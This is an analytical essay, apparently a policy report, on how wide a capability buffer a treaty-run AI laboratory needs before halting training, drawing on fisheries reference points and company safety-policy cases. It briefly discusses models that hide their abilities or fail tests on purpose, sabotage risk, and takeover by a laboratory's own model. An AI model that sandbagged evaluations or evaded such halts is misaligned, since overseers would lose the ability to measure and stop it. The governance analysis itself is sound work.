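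In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added "tracked capability levels" below its critical levels. A tracked level marks the point at which a model could cause significant but not severe harm, so it is a separate threshold for lesser harm rather than an alert threshold. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) says the new levels should help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes this earlier layer. But it points out that the tracked and critical levels for weapons such as biological ones differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and that the framework does not explain how to tell them apart. Without that explanation, nobody can measure how much warning the lower level gives of the higher one.

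The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin but leaves its size to the developer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft as signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Measure 4.1 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for capability gains after the assessment, which are *r*(*t* + *s*) in the formula, for under-elicitation, which is *g*, and for the possibility that safeguards fail. The chapter also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments, which is needed to estimate σ. The formula has no term for safeguard failure because the joint laboratory's halt does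 not depend on safeguards working, but a charter that let training continue behind strong safeguards would need one.

Developers must report their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they normally have to update this report at least every six months. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. If the AI Office collected these reports over several years, it could compare the margins with later test results. The charter's founders could use such a record to estimate *g* and σ, though six months is a long interval, because effective compute growing tenfold a year would more than triple between updates.

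### How fisheries set the distance

Governments that share a fish stock have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They want to keep the stock above the size at which it may fail to replenish itself, but nobody can count the fish. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 covers stocks that straddle the boundary between national waters and the high seas, and species that migrate long distances. It requires states to be more cautious when information is poor, to set precautionary reference points for each stock, and to keep the risk of passing a limit very low.

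The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, turns this kind of principle into numbers. ICES (2017) describes the precautionary reference points it uses to judge the state of a stock. The lower one, Blim, is the mass of spawning fish below which reproduction is likely to suffer. The warning level, Bpa, lies above it:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

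Here σ is the uncertainty in the natural logarithm of the estimated stock. On that log scale, Bpa is 1.645σ above Blim, which is the last term of the AI formula. With a σ of 0.2, which ICES often uses when it has no better estimate, Bpa is about 1.4 times Blim. If the estimate is exactly at Bpa, there is roughly a 5% chance that the true stock is below Blim.

The fisheries formula treats an estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low, so it has no term for the usual gap between an estimate and the true value. AI tests more often underestimate capability than overestimate it. The formula also leaves out growth, because ICES typically forecasts the stock a year or two ahead when it advises on catches.

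States have agreed to buffers of this kind. In 1999, the states that share the Norwegian spring-spawning herring agreed to keep the stock above a limit of 2.5 million tonnes, and to adjust the rate of fishing to let it recover if it fell below 5 million tonnes. This warning level is twice the limit, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.42 in the ICES formula. The agreement did not require states to stop all fishing at the warning level, which probably made a wide buffer easier to accept. The joint laboratory's buffer is harder to widen because its alert stops all training.

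Fisheries scientists can estimate σ because they have decades of catch records and surveys. They can tell a fish's age from growth rings in its ear bones, and they assess the same stock every year. As a generation of fish passes through the catch, scientists learn how large it was and can check their earlier estimates. Some stocks have also collapsed, which gives evidence of where the limit lies. ICES keeps its figures under review but considers its targets for sustainable yield valid for as long as five to ten years, according to its *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022).

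AI testers have very little of this. Each model is new, and elicitation methods change within months. Nobody has watched a model cross the joint laboratory's danger line and then looked back at its earlier test scores. Developers seldom retest old models to see how much more they could do with new methods.

The founders could start such a record by re-testing every earlier model once a year with the best current methods. A short record needs a larger multiplier, because *g* and σ are rough guesses. If gaps follow a bell curve, the multiplier for a record of *n* models rises from 1.645 to the corresponding value from Student's *t*-distribution times √(1 + 1/*n*), which is about 1.9 for ten models and 2.3 for five. With five models, the joint laboratory's buffer would grow from 31 points to about 36.

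Inspectors could instead set the buffer at the largest gap they have ever recorded, which does not require assuming that gaps follow a bell curve. If the new model is no different in kind from the *n* before it, the chance that its gap will be the largest yet is 1/(*n* + 1). They would need 19 earlier models to bring that chance down to 5%, and few laboratories have 19 comparable models.

Fisheries also separate the calculation from the decision. ClientEarth's *Linking the law to biological reference points used in scientific advice* explains that people often interpret the legal wording of EU fisheries policy differently. ICES translates that wording into catch figures, but ministers from the member states set the actual limits and can exceed the scientific advice. If the joint laboratory's charter also made the inspectors' alert threshold advisory, the founders could overrule it when a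 halt became inconvenient.

### When the warning signs come late

The formula assumes that a model's score rises before the model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can rely on this. Developers look for "precursor" abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For this to work, the precursors must exist, be measurable, and appear early enough to leave time for a response.

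Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways in which the plan could fail. In the first, the precursor appears before the dangerous ability, but the dangerous ability follows before the next test. The laboratory could guard against this with more frequent tests or a larger buffer. In the second, the two appear together because something else causes both. For example, a new training method might improve a model's long-term planning enough for it to complete both the practice tasks and the full attack. Better elicitation could have the same effect on a model that is already trained. A larger buffer would not help in these cases, because the score would not indicate danger until the model already had the dangerous ability.

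In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, successive models completed more and more of the steps, so partial success came before full success. But in February 2026 the average was still under a third of the steps, and by April a newer model had completed the whole attack in some of its attempts. The comparison is rough because the averages come from runs with a fairly small computing budget. Still, a laboratory that assumed progress would continue at the earlier rate would have expected full success much later.

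A charter can depend less on particular warning signs by basing the alert on a broad measure such as effective compute, which rises with training whatever order the abilities appear in. But the founders then have to estimate how much effective compute a dangerous model would need, and that estimate is also uncertain. Suppose one standard deviation of this estimate is a factor of three. If the errors are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale, and the combined σ is √(0.301² + 0.477²), or about 0.56. The buffer in the earlier table would grow from a factor of 28 to about 75.

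This reply works only if the dangerous ability depends mainly on scale, so it fails if a breakthrough lets a small model do what previously took a large one. For misuse, a thorough test of the finished model could still catch a sudden jump in ability, as Barnett and Thiergart accept. But the joint laboratory's danger line concerns a model that acts without human help, and such a model might act before that test.

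### A limit on training compute

A treaty could also limit the size of training runs instead of using capability tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not.

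Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new runs of the size that produced models already in public use. The limit is in effect a very wide buffer. Inspectors would have to find the chips and check how they were being used, but would not have to elicit a model's capabilities through tests it could fail on purpose. The agreement would therefore require any concentration of computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in monitored facilities.

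The limit applies to raw computation, though, and better algorithms and data make each operation accomplish more. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, so that the limit leaves a thousandfold buffer. If better methods tripled the value of each operation every year, the buffer would be gone in a little over six years. It would become too small in less than four, because part of it has to cover elicitation, and the gap and uncertainty from the earlier table together require a factor of about 16.

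For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. Their thresholds could change after the agreement took effect. Interviews and whistleblowers would help detect violations of the research restrictions, but research is harder to monitor than chips because a few people with a small computer can work on an algorithm. Developers could also keep improving the scaffolds around models they trained before the ban.

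If the joint laboratory's purpose is to build frontier models, it could not accept a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But it could limit each training run relative to the last model its inspectors had fully tested. If no run could exceed twice that model's effective compute without a new full test, the charter's drafters would not need to forecast growth between tests, because the laboratory would have to wait for the inspectors before exceeding that limit. The inspectors would still have to measure gains from new algorithms, and the buffer would still have to cover the elicitation gap.

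## How a buffer changes the number of false halts

A wider buffer catches more dangerous models but also causes more false halts. The number of extra false halts depends mostly on how much the tests' errors vary from one model to the next. An invented example, with simpler numbers than the joint laboratory's 100 tasks, shows why.

The example measures capability in doublings of task length. If the danger line is the ability to finish tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, a model that can finish 25-hour tasks is two doublings below it. The example assumes that test results are one doubling too low on average, and that their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. It leaves out growth between tests. A halt counts as false if the model is two or more doublings below the line, and as early if it is less than two doublings below.

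If the buffer is *B* doublings, a model *d* doublings below the line triggers a halt with probability

Φ(*B* − 1 − *d*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average. With no buffer, a model exactly at the line scores one doubling too low on average. It triggers a halt only if the error happens to be a full standard deviation more favourable than usual, which occurs 16% of the time. For a model two doublings short, the error would have to be three standard deviations from the average, and the chance is 0.1%.

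To stop 95% of models at the line, the sizing formula gives a buffer of 1 + 1.645 = 2.645 doublings. The same buffer also stops 36% of models that are two doublings below the line.

| True level | Halted with no buffer | Halted with a buffer of 1 | Halted with a buffer of 2.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the danger line | 16% | 50% | 95% |
| One doubling below | 2.3% | 16% | 74% |
| Two doublings below | 0.1% | 2.3% | 36% |
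| Three doublings below | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Four doublings below | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.9% |

### Why most halts can be false

The probability that a halted model is dangerous depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of tested models that really are at the halt threshold. This probability can be far from 95% even if the test stops 95% of dangerous models.

Suppose inspectors test 100 models, of which 10 are at the line and 90 are two doublings below it. With the 2.645 buffer, they halt an average of 9.5 models from the first group and 32.5 from the second, so 77% of the halts are false. That share would be 28% if half the models were at the line, and 97% if only one in 100 were.

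The buffer causes more false halts, but it makes a verdict that training may continue much more reliable. If 10 in 100 models are at the line, then with the buffer, fewer than 1% of the models that do not trigger a halt are at the line. Without a buffer, the figure is 8.6%, hardly better than the 10% the inspectors started with, although 93% of the few halts would be justified. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a low score proves little on its own. However, a score below a wide buffer can be good evidence that a model is not yet dangerous, but only if the inspectors have estimated the tests' errors correctly.

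### Five models, or one model many times

A charter that runs for years will test more than one model. If five models are each two doublings short, and the errors are independent, the chance that none of them triggers a halt is 0.639⁵, or about 11%. The chance of at least one false halt is therefore about 89%, and the average number is 1.8. Founders who accept a 36% error rate for one test may not realise that it makes a false halt very likely over the life of the project.

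Repeated tests of a single growing model are harder to analyse, because a model whose capabilities are hard to elicit in March will probably still be hard to elicit in May. If its error never changes, the model has a 36% chance of causing a false halt by the time it comes within two doublings of the line, whether the inspectors test it twice or 20 times.

If each test instead has an independent error, every test is another chance of a false halt. Suppose the model doubles its capability every four months and the inspectors start testing when it is five doublings short. The chance of a false halt rises to 55% with a test every two months and to 74% with monthly tests. Real errors are probably partly shared between tests and partly independent, since inspectors tend to reuse the same tools but luck varies between runs.

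Frequent testing shortens the time in which a model can become more capable unnoticed, which is a good reason for a charter to require it. The founders could avoid most of the extra false halts that frequent testing causes by acting on an average of the last few scores, but the average would lag behind a quickly improving model.

### What each part of the buffer does

One doubling of the 2.645 corrects the tests' average error. The other 1.645 covers the uncertainty, and the two parts have very different costs.

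Suppose inspectors test a growing model continuously, and the test error stays the same. With a buffer of one doubling, the halt comes exactly at the danger line on average, with half of the halts too soon and half too late. On average, the buffer therefore only removes the delay of one doubling that the tests would otherwise have caused.

The remaining 1.645 doublings make every halt come that much earlier. Most halts then come before the line, as the founders intended, but some come far before it.

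| Buffer | False halts | Early halts | Halts after the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |
| 1 (average error only) | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| 2.645 (average error and uncertainty) | 36% | 59% | 5% |

The split between early and false halts depends on the distance limit the founders chose, which was two doublings. With the same buffer and tests, a limit of one doubling would make 74% of the halts false, while a limit of three would make only 9% false. The parties therefore have to fix the limit before any halt.

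### How many months the halt comes forward

If capability doubles every four months, the average delay is 6.6 months, the time that 1.645 doublings take. One halt in 20 would come more than 13 months before the line. False halts would come almost 11 months before it on average.

A doubling time of four months is close to recent estimates, although these differ by method and subject. The 4.7-month estimate for hacking tasks dates from February 2026. Three months earlier, the estimate was 8 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates about 6 months, using the pattern of models' successes and failures to infer how long tasks would take people, without having to time people on each one.

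| Estimate | Doubling time | Average time by which the uncertainty part brings the halt forward |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 months | 6.6 months |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 6.9 months |
| AISI's hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 7.7 months |
| *BRIDGE* | About 6 months | 9.9 months |
| AISI's hacking tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 13.2 months |

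AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. When capability jumps like this, a single release may use up a buffer that was expected to last half a year.

Progress may also be speeding up inside companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the example's doubling time fell from four months to two, the same buffer would bring the halt forward by only 3.3 months. A false halt would then set the project back by less calendar time, but the parties would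 also have less time to react to a real one.

Some doublings of task length add more difficulty than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so a buffer measured in doublings makes more sense for current models than for those of a few years ago.

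### What better measurement buys

If inspectors could cut the standard deviation from one doubling to half a doubling, a buffer of 1 + 1.645 × 0.5, or 1.82 doublings, would still stop 95% of models at the line. It would stop 0.9% of models two doublings below the line, instead of 36%. The chance of at least one false halt among five such models would fall from 89% to less than 5%. On average, halts would come 3.3 months before the line instead of 6.6.

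False halts fall so sharply because better measurement helps twice. It makes large errors rarer, and it lets the founders move the alert threshold closer to the line. For any standard deviation σ, a buffer set for 95% detection stops a model two doublings short with probability

Φ(1.645 − 2/σ)

| Standard deviation (doublings) | Buffer for 95% detection | Models two doublings short that are halted | Average time brought forward |
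|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.9% | 3.3 months |
| 0.75 | 2.23 | 15% | 4.9 months |
| 1 | 2.645 | 36% | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 4.29 | 74% | 13.2 months |

The average error does not appear in this formula. Better elicitation that raised every model's score by one doubling would let the founders cut the buffer to 1.645 but leave both error rates unchanged. To reduce false halts, elicitation has to make the remaining gap more predictable, for example by raising scores most for the models that are hardest to elicit.

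Repeating a test removes only the errors that change between runs. Suppose luck contributes a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, and errors that persist in every run, such as those from a weak scaffold, contribute 0.8. The combined standard deviation is one doubling, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Even unlimited repetition would leave a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, and about 20% of the models two doublings short would still trigger a halt.

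Measurements of task length have errors of this persistent kind, and the time a task takes a person is an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move every model's time horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. That is slightly more than the example's whole standard deviation. This error would matter less if the founders set the danger line using the same tasks and human times, since the line and the scores would then move together.

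The uncertainty may also grow as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The available tests are starting to become too easy. AISI's hacking estimates rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper limit of METR's estimate was more than seven doublings above the estimate itself, compared with two in the example. A charter that relied on such a measurement would need a buffer so wide that it would stop almost everything. Longer and harder tasks may therefore do more to prevent false halts than any change to the halting rule.

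The tests could also overstate capability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, or about five doublings too high. Naam says the gap is growing.

If the danger line describes real work of this kind, and the tests read one doubling too high instead of one too low, the 2.645-doubling buffer would stop 95% of the models that were two doublings short of the line. The comparison does not settle the matter for a treaty, because everyday use inside a company shows less than a determined attacker might get from the same model. Many hacking tasks are also closer to a benchmark than to office work, since a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. But founders who assume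 that every test understates danger could be correcting for an error that does not exist.

### A second test before the halt

A charter could have the first alert trigger a closer test, and require a halt to training only if the second result also reaches an alert threshold. Suppose the first test is the ordinary one with the 2.645 buffer, and the closer test has half the uncertainty of the first, a buffer of 1.82, and errors independent of the first test's.

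A model at the line has a 95% chance of triggering each alert, so the rule stops 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of such models. A model two doublings short of the line has a 0.36 × 0.009, or about 0.3%, chance of triggering both. The chance of at least one false halt among five of these models is less than 2%. However, requiring both alerts doubles the share of missed crossings, from 5% to 10%.

The founders could restore 95% detection by widening the two buffers to 2.95 and 1.98 doublings. False halts would then rise to about 1% of models two doublings short, roughly the same rate as if the inspectors gave every model only the closer test. Testing in two stages therefore saves work, since only about 2% of models four doublings short would need the closer test, but at equal detection it doesn't reduce errors more than using the closer test alone.

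The assumption that the two tests' errors are independent matters less than it seems to. If the errors always moved together, a model that was unusually easy to elicit in one test would also be easy to elicit in the other. The original rule would then stop 95% of models at the line and 0.9% of those two doublings short of it, the same rates as the closer test alone.

A wrong estimate of the average gap does far more damage. Suppose the test results are two doublings too low on average, perhaps because the model hides some of its ability or someone has invented a better scaffold.

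| Rule | Stops at the line if the average gap is one doubling | Stops at the line if it is two |
|---|---|---|
| First test only, buffer of 2.645 | 95% | 74% |
| Closer test only, buffer of 1.82 | 95% | 36% |
| Halt only if both tests raise an alert | 90% | 27% |
| Halt if either test raises an alert | 99.8% | 83% |

The more precise test does worse here because its readings cluster around the wrong value and its narrow buffer leaves no room for a gap of two doublings. The ordinary test has a wider buffer, intended for random error, which also covers part of the mistake. Halting if either test raises an alert would protect better against a wrong gap, but it would also stop 37% of the models two doublings short.

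A safer design would widen the second buffer to allow for uncertainty about the average gap. If the founders think their estimate of that average could be off by half a doubling (one standard deviation), the combined σ is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, and the buffer becomes 2.16 doublings. If the average gap then turned out to be two doublings, the closer test would stop 63% of models at the line instead of 36%. The wider buffer would also cause more false halts, stopping up to about 12% of models two doublings below the line instead of 0.9%.

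The closer test also takes time. METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. A full attempt to elicit a model's abilities could take two months. If training continued during those months, a model whose time horizon doubles every four months would gain half a doubling. The second buffer would have to grow by the same amount, and the closer test would then stop 9% of the models that are two doublings short of the threshold.

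The charter could instead suspend training until the closer test is finished. The inspectors would then suspend training on 36% of the models that are two doublings short of the threshold, but would soon let almost all of it resume. The parties would also have to agree in advance whether two months of idle computers counts as a pause or a false halt.

### Whether stopping too early does harm

A false halt leaves computers and staff idle while developers outside the charter keep working. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If the joint laboratory was at the frontier and halted 6.6 months before its model would have reached the danger line, open-weight models might match the halted model at about the time it would have reached that line. A treaty that also bound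 the developers of open-weight models would prevent this.

The project's safety research would also suffer if it depended on the laboratory's own models. A model halted 1.645 doublings below the line can finish tasks about a third as long as a model at the line can. After a false halt, the model can finish tasks at most a quarter as long as a model at the line can.

*AI pause the case for ASAP* lists this loss of research help among the common reasons for pausing later. Another is that political support may allow only a limited number of months of pausing, so stopping now uses up time the world will need when models are more dangerous. The public may also turn against safety measures if a pause damages the economy and no danger appears. In the example, if each false halt lasted three months, five models that were each two doublings short would use up an average of 5.4 months of the time the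 parties are willing to pause.

The post disputes these reasons. Like Westover, it points out that stopping takes time, and it adds that once everyone is confident that the current models are dangerous, it will be late to start building the means to pause. It also argues that a first pause would make a second one easier, because people who now think a pause is impossible would have seen one. A reader who replied agrees that having the means to pause would help, but thinks most of the benefit comes from building them, even if nobody uses them. That reader expects the best time for a pause to be more than a year away.

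The time it takes to stop is a good reason for a buffer, but the sizing formula already accounts for it by including growth between an alert and the stop. Founders who cited this delay again to widen the part of the buffer that covers uncertainty would count it twice. The laboratory could also practice stopping without a false halt, by rehearsing on a date it announced beforehand.

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity. The essay supports "building the brakes", meaning that societies should have the option to restrain AI if evidence shows they need it. Carlsmith also warns that poorly calibrated restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. It could also create an "overhang", in which progress accumulates during the restraint and then reaches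 a society that has not adapted to it. For the joint laboratory, an overhang would mean faster growth after the halt, so the next model could cross the buffer in less time than the founders had planned for.

Carlsmith replies to opponents of restraint that safety research takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios, developers who do not slow down will cause humanity's extinction or permanent loss of control. A laboratory can restart training after a false halt, with some loss, but it could not undo a takeover by its own model. This difference justifies accepting many false halts to avoid each missed crossing, but it does not determine how many the founders should accept.

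The rough estimate here uses the earlier mix of models, with one in ten at the line and the rest two doublings short, and the single test with a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Wider buffer | Detection at the line | Models two doublings short that are halted | Extra false halts per extra crossing caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2.645 | From 50% to 95% | From 2.3% to 36% | 7 |
| From 2.645 to 3.33 | From 95% to 99% | From 36% to 63% | 60 |
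| From 3.33 to 4.09 | From 99% to 99.9% | From 63% to 86% | About 230 |

Someone who considered a missed crossing 100 times as bad as a false halt would widen the buffer to 3.33 doublings but not to 4.09. At a ratio of 1,000, they would widen it further. The calculation treats every false halt as equally bad, so it leaves out the possibility that the parties stop obeying alerts after several false ones.

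The ratio also depends on what happens after a model crosses the line without triggering the alert. If its error stays the same and testing continues, the model's score keeps rising until it triggers the alert. With the 2.645 buffer, late halts come an average of 0.4 doublings, or about 1.7 months, after the model crosses the line. That delay may do no harm if the concern is misuse of a model that is still unreleased and secure. A model that can act without human help could do irreversible damage in those weeks, so the joint laboratory has more reason to accept false halts than a body whose charter covers only misuse.

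## What happened when company models neared their thresholds

No treaty has yet ordered a halt, so there are no treaty halts to check for false alarms. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their own safety policies and had to decide what to do as their models approached those thresholds. In 2025, three companies raised alarms without proof of danger. All three added safeguards or tests while continuing to train and release models.

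### The alarms of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter protections (AI Safety Level 3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. In one test, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

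Anthropic responded by activating the stricter protections. These included automatic filters (classifiers) that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security against theft. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' blog post on the company's disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A charter's inspectors would therefore need to check that the laboratory fully carries out whatever an alert requires.

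In July 2025, OpenAI similarly gave a "High" rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs on its own virtual computer. "High" is OpenAI's level for models that meaningfully help novices. In the system card, a report published with the model, OpenAI called the rating precautionary and said there was no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. OpenAI trained the system to refuse more requests and monitored conversations for biological content. Three weeks later, it gave GPT-5 the same rating, also as a precaution.

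Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. It planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the early-warning threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and Google added precautionary safeguards while it studied the model further.

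Google DeepMind's alerts were probably early, since the company reported in November 2025 that the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level. This does not mean the alerts were false, but it is unclear how early they were, and the company relied on its own tests to assess Gemini 3 Pro.

No one has yet determined whether Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had reached their thresholds. The lack of a known attack is weak evidence that they had not, because the safeguards may have prevented one or nobody may have tried. Finding that a 2026 model is dangerous would not help much either, because these two models, from 2025, were weaker.

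### Trials in a real laboratory

The most direct later evidence comes from the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet.

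| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

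These results make a very large benefit for novices unlikely, but a smaller one that might matter is still possible. About four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial could have come out this way even if AI raised the true completion rate by about 6 percentage points, which would nearly double it. The trial would have needed about 640 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

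Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real biological materials, and calls the results ambiguous. It says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A joint laboratory that waited for a larger trial would have the same problem unless it stopped training in the meantime. In July 2026, a research agenda agreed by experts from 13 countries still listed studies of this kind, paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, among the priorities for biological security (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

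### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its biological tests. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either, because knowing the right answers is only part of making a weapon.

Anthropic had expected to add safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, and to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act as well. Instead, it found the capability levels it had set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It added the safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

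For the joint laboratory, how long uncertainty lasts may matter as much as whether it arises. Anthropic's question about biological weapons was unresolved in May 2025 and remained so nine months later. A charter that required training to stop until the inspectors reached a firm answer would have halted it for at least that long, while one that allowed training until they proved danger would have let the model keep improving throughout. More testing does not necessarily shorten the wait, so the founders would need to decide in advance what happens when the evidence does not establish whether a model is dangerous.

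### A procedure for tests that alarm too soon

Anthropic's original policy from 2023 did cover the possibility of a mistaken alarm. If a test gave a warning and the protections for the next safety level were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. What followed depended on the findings, as Anthropic set out:

| What the investigation found | What Anthropic promised to do |
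|---|---|
| The test was too conservative, and the model was not close to dangerous | Write new tests and update the policy before resuming |
| The model was close to dangerous | Stay paused until it had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place |
| The model had already passed the threshold during training | Lock down the weights at once, and convene executives to decide whether to delete them |
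| A model already in use could pass the tests after all, because testers had under-elicited it | Stop supplying new customers, and review existing uses for serious risks |

To apply its sixfold buffer, Anthropic had to measure how far a model was from danger, but it could not do so with confidence. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly at the time.

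The review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. One round of testing finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation methods. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so that testers would not have to rush. The longer interval was a reasonable trade for better measurements, but the buffer would have to cover twice as much growth between tests.

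When the biological alarm was triggered in May 2025, Anthropic had the next level's protections ready, so it did not need to pause. The case therefore provides little evidence about how the company would have handled a disputed halt.

### Removing the implied promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as dropping a pledge to pause.

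Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It also cited the zone of ambiguity, political resistance to regulation, and security standards that no company could meet alone. The research organisation RAND described one such standard, for stopping the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, says the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but concedes that readers could easily have thought them binding.

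The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

In their GovAI paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny if it broke an explicit promise to pause. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release would, in their view, have less effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding similar reports, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

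They are still fairly positive overall. They already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the previous version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think it is better for Anthropic to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour, or to exploit the exception and play down the added risk. Anthropic also kept its existing protections, and its risk reports cover some unreleased models that it uses internally.

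A treaty that bound every frontier developer would remove much of the competitive reason for weakening the commitment, but it would not make the tests less ambiguous. A joint laboratory competing with developers outside the treaty would still have both problems.

Version 3.0 also replaced the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate that work, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer promised the safety case that crossing the lower threshold would have required. Anthropic did not ignore the difficulty, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But under a treaty, changing a threshold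 just before a model crossed it would need the consent of every party.

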